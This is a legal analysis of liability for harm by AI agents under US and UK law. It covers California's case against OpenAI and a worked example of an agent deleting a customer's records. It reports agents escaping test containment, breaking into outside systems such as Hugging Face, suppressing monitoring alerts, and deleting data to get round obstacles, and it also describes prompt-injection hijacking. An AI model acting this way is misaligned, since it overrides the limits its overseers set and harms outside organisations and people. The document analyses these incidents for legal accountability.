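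Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. First, developers would owe a duty to take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Second, a claimant who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

He draws on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) to support the duty. In that case, New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligent supervision because the bank allegedly should have known that its employee was likely to commit fraud. The court allowed the claim even though the loss was purely economic. The comparison is persuasive when a developer's tests have already shown that its model works around restrictions.

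The table applies each approach to the worked example.

| Approach | Hijacked agent | Manager's order | Agent acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbosch: existing negligence law | Helps if permissions or supervision were inadequate | Adds little to the claim against the firm | Helps if this type of harm was foreseeable |
| Ayres and Balkin: objective standards | Firm and provider must reasonably reduce the risk | Manager's real intention counts, and the provider must plan for foreseeable misuse | Court can presume that the deletion was intentional |
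| Abraham and Sharkey: different rules for different settings | Negligence may suit the firm and product liability the provider | Intentional torts suit the manager's conduct | Court can assess the design without explaining the agent's choice |
| Ramakrishnan: expanded negligence | New duty may apply, but a successful attack may not prove a malfunction | Developer may be liable for carelessly releasing an agent that obeys unlawful orders | New duty and malfunction rule both fit well |
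| Calo: strict liability is unlikely | Outsider bears the loss if everyone was careful | Intentional wrongdoing makes strict liability unnecessary against the firm | Outsider must prove inadequate testing, monitoring or safeguards |

Herbosch is probably right that courts can judge whether a company used an agent carelessly. But he leaves the rules on recoverable harm largely unchanged, and those rules are the customer's biggest problem. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would address that problem, because deleting another company's records without permission could be an intentional tort if a person did it. The customer would still need to prove carelessness and persuade a court to recognise the new duty.

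## What do US statutes and public enforcers add?

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act treats damage to data as harm in its own right and lets victims sue. This solves the customer's biggest problem for claims under the Act, because a court need not decide whether deleted records are property. However, the Act's main rules require intent, so it is most useful after the manager's order. Consumer-protection laws let public officials act against a company that was merely careless, but victims rarely receive any money from those cases. Several states have passed laws on AI, but none of these laws contains a duty like the one in Article 15 of the EU AI Act.

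### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. He brought one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta bases the nuisance claim on the danger to critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

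The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models often take destructive and deceptive actions to finish a task, yet tested them without the safeguards it adds to released products. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

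According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc lists incidents from the complaint involving the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, from which agents took data. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state says some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

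The internal warnings between May and early July are better evidence of foreseeability than the 80 similar attacks. The state itself says that OpenAI and others identified those attacks only after the one on Hugging Face, so OpenAI may not have known about them in July. The 80 attacks matter more for OpenAI's future tests, because it could hardly claim to be surprised by another escape.

The state also accuses OpenAI of deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but the state alleges that it broke its own internal policies. Boone adds that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.

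OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps may persuade a judge that a broad court order is unnecessary. The argument about other laboratories is weaker, because a shared failing is not a defence, as the court held against the tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. That argument may even help the state, since a danger that the whole industry recognises is easier to foresee.

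No court has ruled on these allegations. Bonta repeated them in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Can poor containment be unfair to outsiders?

California argues in its complaint that people who rely on connected computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. OpenAI gains from testing quickly, while part of the risk falls on strangers, most of whom never agreed to the tests and who need not be OpenAI's customers. The state therefore treats weak containment as a wrong separate from anything OpenAI said about it. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes the state as objecting to "deficient safety procedures" as well as to misleading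 statements.

To succeed on this point, the state must show that the practice was unfair, and California's courts have not settled on one test for that. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. There the state could argue, much as in *Carroll Towing*, that cutting off a test's internet connection is a small burden compared with the harm of a break-in. Other courts require a link to a policy in an existing law, and there the state could cite the ban on computer intrusion.

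The state has some advantages over a private claimant because it does not have to prove that OpenAI intended harm or that anyone lost money. For the deception claim, it needs to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public.

OpenAI's best objection may be that an internal experiment is not the kind of business practice that consumer law regulates. The legal news service MLex (2026) reports that some observers see a possible mismatch between consumer-protection law and incidents during internal testing of non-commercial products. The state can answer that OpenAI uses these experiments to develop what it sells. The deception claim largely avoids the objection, because OpenAI made its assurances publicly. But that claim protects outsiders only indirectly, since a company could escape it by making no promises about containment.

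To establish a public nuisance, the state must prove a substantial and unreasonable interference with health, property or comfort that affects a considerable number of people. A defendant that helped to create the danger need not own its source. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous.

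Bonta would argue that escaped agents similarly threaten everyone with a connected computer. OpenAI could reply that a risk to everyone differs from an actual interference, and that its agents broke into particular organisations. Courts also disagree about how far nuisance law should extend. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend it to the marketing of opioids.

### What could the state win?

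The state is asking for an injunction to change OpenAI's practices, an order to abate the nuisance, and the surrender of profits from those practices. It is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each responsible defendant.

The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be 80 × $2,500, or $200,000 per defendant, a small sum for OpenAI. Misleading statements can lead to much larger penalties because a court may count each communication as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI may therefore face a larger penalty for inaccurately describing how it contains its agents than for failing to contain them.

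The injunction could help outsiders more than the penalties could. A judge could require OpenAI to verify before each test starts that it is isolated, watch the agents while they run and stop the test after an alert. Each measure addresses a failure that the state alleges.

The case will probably not bring victims much compensation. Smalley reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost. But restitution under the Unfair Competition Law normally means returning money or property that the defendant obtained from the victim, and a company that breaks a database does not receive the money spent on repairing it. The customer in the worked example would face the same limit if it brought its own claim under this law, because private claimants cannot recover damages.

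An attorney general is unlikely to sue a logistics firm over one customer's forecasts. The provider of the firm's purchasing agent is a more plausible target if it has sold thousands of agents with deletion rights they don't need, particularly if it advertised them as safe.

### Other states' enforcers

Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, alleging that it had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment really was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). They told it to preserve evidence, protect whistleblowers from retaliation and stop the tests until it could show that it could run them safely. The states believe OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

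The Pennsylvania announcement describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model, although the company was testing it internally. The difference matters legally because consumer law often deals with the release of dangerous products but seldom with failed experiments.

Alabama later opened its own investigation into whether OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, and issued a subpoena for documents and data (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Even if Alabama never sues, such an investigation may uncover facts that an outsider could not afford to pursue.

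### The federal model of "reasonable security"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has long penalised poor data security under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices that does not mention computers. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

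In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC can treat weak cybersecurity as unfair. Hackers had broken into a hotel group's network three times and stolen the payment details of more than 619,000 guests. As in *Kush*, the case about the stolen chemicals, other people's crimes did not excuse the defendant. The same reasoning could apply to a provider whose agent is vulnerable to hijacking.

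The FTC has also acted for people who had no direct dealings with the company. CardSystems Solutions, which settled with the agency in 2006, processed card payments for shops and exposed the card details of the shops' customers. The unfairness test suits outsiders like these, because someone who did not choose a company's technology can do little to avoid the danger. The customer in the worked example is in a slightly weaker position, because it could have denied the firm's staff permission to delete records. It may also be too large a business to count as a consumer.

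These cases mostly concern data that a company held or services that it ran. The wording of section 5 allows them to be extended to a purchasing agent that deletes records on someone else's portal, since the test depends on injury and not on who stored the data.

The FTC's powers have other limits. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court struck down an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a reasonable security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order about AI agents would therefore need to specify measures such as read-only access by default. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first breach of section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court restricted its power to obtain compensation. Victims cannot sue under section 5 themselves.

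Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew an order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, in response to the Trump administration's policy of removing burdens on AI.

### When is an agent's intrusion a computer crime?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is a criminal law that also lets victims sue. One of its main offences is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information. Others concern damage, which the Act defines to include impairing the integrity or availability of data.

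A civil claim under the CFAA usually requires losses of at least $5,000 within a year. These can include the cost of restoring data and the revenue lost while a service was interrupted, so much of the customer's €300,000 should qualify. The individual's €1,500 falls below the threshold, but the CFAA adds up losses to "1 or more persons", so the individual could probably rely on the customer's loss from the same deletion.

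**The manager's order** fits the CFAA well. The Act makes it an offence to knowingly send a command that intentionally causes damage without authorisation, even if the sender was allowed to access the system. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an IT worker who had deleted an employer's files argued that deleting files was part of the job. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction because permission to delete some files for the employer's purposes was not permission to do damage.

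The manager has a weaker excuse than Thomas because the customer never allowed anyone at the firm to delete anything. The customer's mistake in leaving deletion rights switched on would matter more if the customer sued over access instead of damage. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether a user had entered an off-limits part of a computer, but it left open whether only technical barriers count or whether contracts and policies can also set the limits.

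The hijacking also involves a crime, but the attacker commits it. The logistics firm did not intend to damage the portal, and its poor security does not make it the intruder. The customer therefore has a good claim against the attacker, but will probably never find them.

**The agent acting on its own** is the hardest case. The employee wanted to clear the mismatches and did not intend to damage the portal. Other parts of the CFAA cover reckless or wholly unintended damage, but only if the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. The customer had authorised the firm to read its forecasts, so those offences probably do not apply either.

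The CFAA gives outsiders even less recourse against the companies that built the agent, because it bars civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A provider that carelessly shipped an agent with too many permissions would rely on that exclusion in all three variants.

### Whose access is it?

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon had tried to block the assistant and had demanded that Perplexity stop. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site.

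On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set aside that order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court held that the user who gives the assistant a task, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its CFAA claim. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that a claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reasons. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

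In the worked example's terms, Perplexity is the provider and the shopper resembles a deployer. The ruling therefore protects the purchasing agent's provider but leaves the logistics firm exposed to liability. The manager could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent entered the portal, because on the court's reasoning the person who set the task entered it.

The decision may not last. Yona reports in FindLaw that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case. Amazon argues that the ruling weakens website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The decision also concerned a preliminary order, so it did not settle whether Perplexity broke the law. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on the facts presented to it.

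An outside platform can still try to withdraw permission for access. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) cites *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that continued access to a site after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised, even though users had shared their passwords.

The customer could tell the logistics firm in writing that the firm's AI agents may no longer enter the portal. If the firm knowingly kept sending the agent there, it would arguably be accessing the portal intentionally and without authorisation. The customer could then rely on the parts of the CFAA that cover unintended damage, even if the agent deleted the forecasts on its own. A court might resist this argument if the customer still allowed the firm's staff to use the same accounts. Even so, the letter is easy to send and could considerably improve the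 customer's legal position.

### Can a laboratory "intend" what its agents do?

OpenAI's agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face, so the main question in that case is intent. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the CFAA would probably prohibit the agents' conduct if a human had done it. The difficulty is that no individual directed the agents' conduct. *AI Gone Rogue*, an August 2026 note by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish for the law firm Ballard Spahr, raises the same problem for companies whose agents break into other systems.

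The Perplexity ruling does not settle the question of intent. Independent Tribune notes that the ruling involved agents acting for human users, and that no court has decided how to determine intent when a program causes the intrusion. OpenAI's staff are the nearest equivalent of the user because they set the task, but they asked the agents to solve a security test, not to enter Hugging Face's systems.

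A claimant could argue that OpenAI knew enough by 7 July, when it resumed testing after agents had taken control of an internal service, but that looks more like recklessness than intent. The claimant could also ask the court to treat the agents' purpose as the company's, as Ayres and Balkin's presumption would allow. One agent's description of its own attack as "arguably unauthorized" would then be very damaging evidence.

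Courts have good reason to be cautious about reading "intentionally" broadly, because the CFAA uses the same words to define crimes and civil claims, and the Supreme Court generally expects courts to read such words consistently. A judge who broadened the term to help Hugging Face recover its costs might also make careless researchers criminally liable. Congress could avoid this problem by creating a separate civil claim for carelessly releasing or running an agent that breaks into computers.

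### What do state AI laws require?

California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and Colorado has passed one on automated decisions. None of these laws requires an ordinary business agent to be robust.

| Law | Who must comply | Main rule | Robustness duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mainly large developers of the most powerful models | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents | Only as far as the developer's own framework creates one |
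| California's AB 316 | Anyone sued over AI that they developed, modified or used | No defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most powerful models | Publish safety plans and report incidents | No general duty |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed | Developers and deployers of systems that make important decisions about people | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | No |

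SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a robustness duty. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest rules cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will evade oversight. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, compared with a maximum of $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law.

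However, a catastrophic risk under SB 53 means one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The customer's €300,000 loss is far below that threshold. Under the reporting rules, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in as serious as the one at Hugging Face might therefore fall outside both categories.

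New York's RAISE Act originally included a ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed on a version closer to California's SB 53, which mainly requires published safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours. The New York law is due to take effect in January 2027 and, like SB 53, gives outsiders no right to sue.

AB 316 is much more useful to the customer and the individual. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used AI cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule has no size threshold, so it covers the logistics firm as well as the provider and the model developer. It matters most when the agent acts on its own, because a company might otherwise describe the deletion as the agent's independent decision.

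AB 316 removes one defence but creates no new claim, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, warns that any organisation whose agent can reach other companies' systems has a legal problem, but that would go too far as a reading of AB 316.

Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, imposes a duty to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. The legislature later postponed it and reconsidered its terms. A deployer might breach that duty if its recruitment agent were hijacked and rejected applicants because of their race, but would not breach it if the purchasing agent deleted the company's forecasts.

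### Would Congress help outsiders or override the states?

Bills in Congress would change the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. That would settle the dispute over whether an agent is a product or a service. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, which would cover the manager's order more directly than ordinary product liability does.

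The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, a House bill from the same month, would instead stop states from enforcing many AI laws for five years. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a similar moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws.

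Proposals for a federal override usually target state laws written specifically for AI and spare those that apply to every industry. An outsider could therefore lose the protections of SB 53, the RAISE Act and possibly AB 316. California could probably still continue its case against OpenAI, because it brought its claims under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

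## How does UK law treat harm by a company's agent?

The UK has no general AI statute, and the government has not introduced a bill for one. An outsider whose records are deleted by an agent must rely mainly on the ordinary law of contract and negligence. The customer in the worked example faces the same obstacle as in Germany and much of the US, because a court may treat its €300,000 loss as pure economic loss. The individual has a better claim than the customer, under data protection law.

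Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government had introduced no such legislation by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power by then either. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

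Many parliamentarians want more than that. Opening a House of Lords debate in June, a peer called for a cross-sector AI bill and criticised the government's "wait-and-see" approach (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In November a Commons committee listed ten gaps in UK law, including weak controls on containment, no mandatory incident reporting and inadequate liability. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) suggests a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Such a duty could protect outsiders more directly than a robustness duty, because it would concern the damage an AI system does rather than how reliably it performs.

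Parliament has made special rules for self-driving vehicles. Interface notes that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves criminal responsibility for the driving from the person in the vehicle to the company behind it. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer must also compensate victims when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. If the logistics firm's self-driving lorry hit the customer's van on a public road, the customer would not need to prove that anyone was careless, but it has no such advantage when the firm's purchasing agent deletes the customer's records.

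### Robustness as a principle

The government's 2023 white paper on AI set out five principles for regulators to apply within their existing powers. *Governance of AI*, a 2024 Commons committee report, lists "safety, security and robustness" first. The principles have no statutory force, so a company does not break the law merely by building a fragile agent.

The government's voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI, published in January 2025, is more specific, asking developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. The logistics firm would have complied by making its agent's access to the customer's portal read-only. The customer cannot sue over a breach of the code but could cite it as evidence, as with the EU's code for model developers.

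### The Taskforce's legal statement

The fullest guide to how English courts may treat AI is a legal statement published on 7 July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The statement covers non-deliberate harm under the private law of England and Wales. It therefore does not deal with Scotland or Northern Ireland, and it gives little guidance on the manager's order, which was deliberate.

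The Taskforce concludes that English law can handle AI without a new liability regime. Contracts will usually settle which of the companies that supply and use a system pays. Where no contract applies, the main question will be negligence. The statement's "application developer" roughly matches the provider in the worked example, and its "foundation model developer" is the model developer.

The statement does not bind any court. Judges may still follow it, because courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements, as Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), for example, the High Court adopted the Taskforce's analysis when it held that bitcoin is property. That question had a yes-or-no answer, whereas liability for an agent depends far more on the facts, so a judge could adopt less of the statement's analysis.

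### Who is liable for software that is not a person?

English law, like US law, makes even a careful employer liable for its employees' wrongs at work. The Taskforce does not extend this rule, known as *vicarious liability*, to AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that vicarious liability requires another legal person to be liable first, and an AI tool is not a legal person. The logistics firm is therefore not vicariously liable for its agent's mistake, though it would be if a purchasing clerk had made the same one.

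The firm is liable for its employees' negligence, such as carelessly giving the agent deletion rights. The firm may also be negligent itself if it chose an unsuitable agent or failed to supervise it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce considers a professional likely to be negligent for using AI without checking its suitability or overseeing its output. A court would probably ask similar questions of a haulage business, though it might expect less expertise.

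In the misuse variant, the firm's liability depends partly on the manager's motive. The Supreme Court held in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020) that a supermarket was not vicariously liable for an employee who published colleagues' payroll data out of a grudge against the company. The manager in the example wanted to help the firm in its dispute with the customer, so the firm is more likely to be liable if the manager committed a tort.

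A few duties are *non-delegable*, meaning a company remains liable even after it hands the work to someone else. Examples include an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) also lists operations that create dangers on the highway. The Taskforce's example is an NHS trust that uses a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust is liable even if it took every reasonable step, although it can seek a contribution from the developer.

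A non-delegable duty protects the people it covers much as strict liability on the deployer would. But *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes such duties as rare, and the firm's relationship with a customer's database resembles none of the established examples. The firm's own warehouse staff would be better protected. If an agent that plans forklift routes caused a collision, the firm could not avoid liability to an injured worker by blaming the agent's provider.

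### Why does autonomy point towards the developer?

According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable. When a person reads a tool's output and decides what to do, that decision may break the link between the developer's mistake and the harm. Nobody at the logistics firm made such a decision before the agent deleted the forecasts.

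A developer might instead argue that the agent's own choice broke the causal link. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce considers an AI's autonomous acts closer to human decisions than other intervening events, but worries that treating them as breaking the link could leave nobody legally responsible. The Taskforce concludes that a "developer and/or deployer" is highly likely to be liable for such acts unless that kind of act was unforeseeable.

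The words "and/or" leave the hardest question open. Elsewhere the Taskforce says a model developer is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model, so much depends on how a court describes the harm. Few model developers could foresee that a haulage firm's agent would delete shipping forecasts, but after the incidents of 2026 all of them can foresee that an agent may destroy something to get round an obstacle. The more general description fits the law better, because English courts, like American ones, generally require only the kind of harm to be foreseeable.

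A&O Shearman also report that the Taskforce expects courts to struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops, so "highly likely" seems rather confident.

The provider is easier to sue than the model developer because it built the agent for purchasing and can predict what the agent will connect to. The Taskforce adds that a provider may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has already issued updates to address risks. A&O Shearman finds this surprising, since it could discourage providers from fixing their products. The firm thinks the danger is limited, because a provider that withholds a fix makes harm more likely and may breach any duty it already owes.

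### What if a third party causes the harm?

English law does not generally require people to prevent strangers from harming others. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema, and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owners were not liable because they had no reason to expect a fire. There are exceptions where the defendant controlled the wrongdoer, assumed responsibility for the victim's safety or created a source of danger.

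The Taskforce compares an AI developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that criminals misuse knives but is not normally liable when they do. A developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances must be for the company to be liable.

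This reasoning largely protects the provider and the model developer from claims over the manager's order. The provider is less protected if it hosts the agent and ignored an alert about the deletion, because it had the power to intervene.

A&O Shearman doubt the comparison with knives, because misuse of an AI model can do far more widespread damage. They also cite *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal refused to dismiss a claim over a worker's death in a Bangladeshi shipbreaking yard. The court thought it arguable that a company which had helped sell the ship for scrap had created a source of danger.

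The comparison with knives fits a hijacked agent less well, because the attacker takes over something that the firm has already set to work. Two older cases are closer:

- In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy street. A boy threw a stone, the horses bolted, and a policeman suffered injuries while stopping them. The van's owners were liable, because they should have expected mischief of that kind.
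- In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company left a minibus in a lay-by with the key in it. Someone stole the minibus and killed a cyclist, but the company was not liable.

The hijacked purchasing agent is more like the horses. The attacker only provokes the agent, which does the damage itself while working for the firm. Public warnings about prompt injection also make the attacker's conduct easy to foresee. The comparison is strongest if the firm gave the agent deletion rights for no good reason, and weakest if the firm restricted the agent sensibly but an unusually skilled attacker still succeeded.

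### Can the outsiders recover for deleted records?

The leading case on pure economic loss is *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973). Contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory, which damaged the metal in its furnace and stopped the factory from processing four more batches. The factory's owner recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the lost profit on it, but nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned on the other four batches.

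The customer must therefore show that the deletion physically damaged something it owned. In *R v Whiteley* (1991), a criminal case, the Court of Appeal held that a hacker had damaged computer disks by altering the magnetic particles on them. Parliament has since provided that changing a computer's contents is not criminal damage unless it impairs the computer's physical condition. That rule covers only criminal damage, so a civil court could still follow *Whiteley*. Even then, the customer would have to own or possess the disk, as the House of Lords required for damaged goods in *The Aliakmon* (1986), and a customer that rents cloud storage usually does neither.

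A claimant probably cannot avoid this difficulty by treating the records themselves as property. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that nobody can possess an electronic database in the way they can possess a physical object. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 allows courts to recognise a new category of property, which includes crypto-tokens, but ordinary business files will probably not qualify, because anyone can copy them and many people can use the copies at once.

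A claimant can also recover economic loss if the defendant assumed responsibility towards them, under *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). The customer could argue that the firm did so when it accepted access to the portal on the understanding that its staff would only read. The customer has had no dealings with the provider or the model developer.

The customer's best claim is again under the freight contract. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a court can usually strike out an unreasonable exclusion of liability for negligence in the firm's standard terms. As in most US states, the court may reduce a negligence award because the customer left deletion rights switched on.

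Proof of intent helps the customer less than it would in Germany. English law has no general tort of deliberately causing financial loss, and in *OBG v Allan* (2007) the House of Lords limited conversion, the tort of interfering with another person's property, to tangible things. Conspiracy to injure someone by unlawful means covers pure economic loss, and a crime can count as the unlawful means. But a conspiracy needs at least two people, so the manager could conspire with a colleague, and arguably with the firm itself, but not with software.

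The individual's negligence claim faces the same doubts about data. Courts may also consider such a claim unnecessary where data protection law already applies. This was partly why the High Court rejected a customer's negligence claim against a hacked retailer in *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021).

### Proving what caused the loss

Claimants must normally show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. That is fairly easy in the worked example, because the records would have survived if either the firm or the provider had withheld deletion rights.

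The test works badly when several companies contribute to the harm. Suppose three hauliers carelessly let their agents flood the customer's portal, and each agent sends traffic equal to 60% of the portal's capacity. Any two agents would crash it, so each haulier can truthfully say that the portal would have crashed without its own agent. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply the rule on *material contribution* here. Under that rule, it may be enough that each haulier's breach contributed materially to the damage. Courts have mainly used the rule in cases of industrial disease and clinical negligence.

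If a defendant failed to keep relevant records, such as logs, the Taskforce suggests that courts can draw inferences or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. It also suggests using simulations to compare how a system behaves with different inputs or guardrails. Anthropic did something similar when it recreated the Mythos 5 break-in and ran newer models through it, but a claimant would need access to the model to do the same.

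### Is the existing law clear enough?

The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, welcomed the Taskforce's project in March 2026, but its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, told the Law Gazette that it "needs to be easier to legally prove what caused AI harm". *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) reports that the society later praised the final statement for providing "much needed clarity". However, a statement of existing law cannot make it easier to prove what caused AI harm. Goldsmith, also in the Law Gazette, admires the statement's practical advice but calls it "context-free" because it ignores the wider dangers of adopting AI.

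Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability by contract to deployers, which are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm. Such a contract cannot remove an outsider's right to sue the developer in negligence. The contract matters to the outsider mainly when the deployer is the only company clearly at fault and cannot afford to pay.

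English courts have adapted to new technology before, as the Taskforce says, but they do so one case at a time. Each change depends on somebody who can afford to sue, and a person who has lost €1,500 will not pay for a test case.

### Product liability and its proposed reform

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it defines a product as goods or electricity. As Freshfields explain, the Act is likely to cover AI mainly when the AI is part of a physical product. For example, a visitor could claim under the Act if the provider built its agent into a warehouse robot that ran over the visitor's foot. The Act probably does not apply to an agent supplied as a download or through a browser.

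The Act would not help either outsider even if software counted as a product. It provides compensation for death, personal injury and damage to property ordinarily used privately, with a minimum of £275 for property claims, and it does not mention data.

The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, is considering both problems. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) asked whether the definition of a product should include software that people download. Its consultation paper of 8 October 2026 provisionally answers yes. The Law Commission's *Product liability* page lists the main proposals, which resemble the EU's new directive:

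| Issue | Law now | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Software and AI supplied digitally | Probably outside the Act | Counts as a product |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Not mentioned | Producer pays compensation |
| Property with mixed private and business use | Depends on the item's ordinary use and what the owner mainly intended | Producer pays compensation |
| Proof of a defect | Claimant must prove it | Rebuttable presumption, and shared risk in exceptionally difficult cases |
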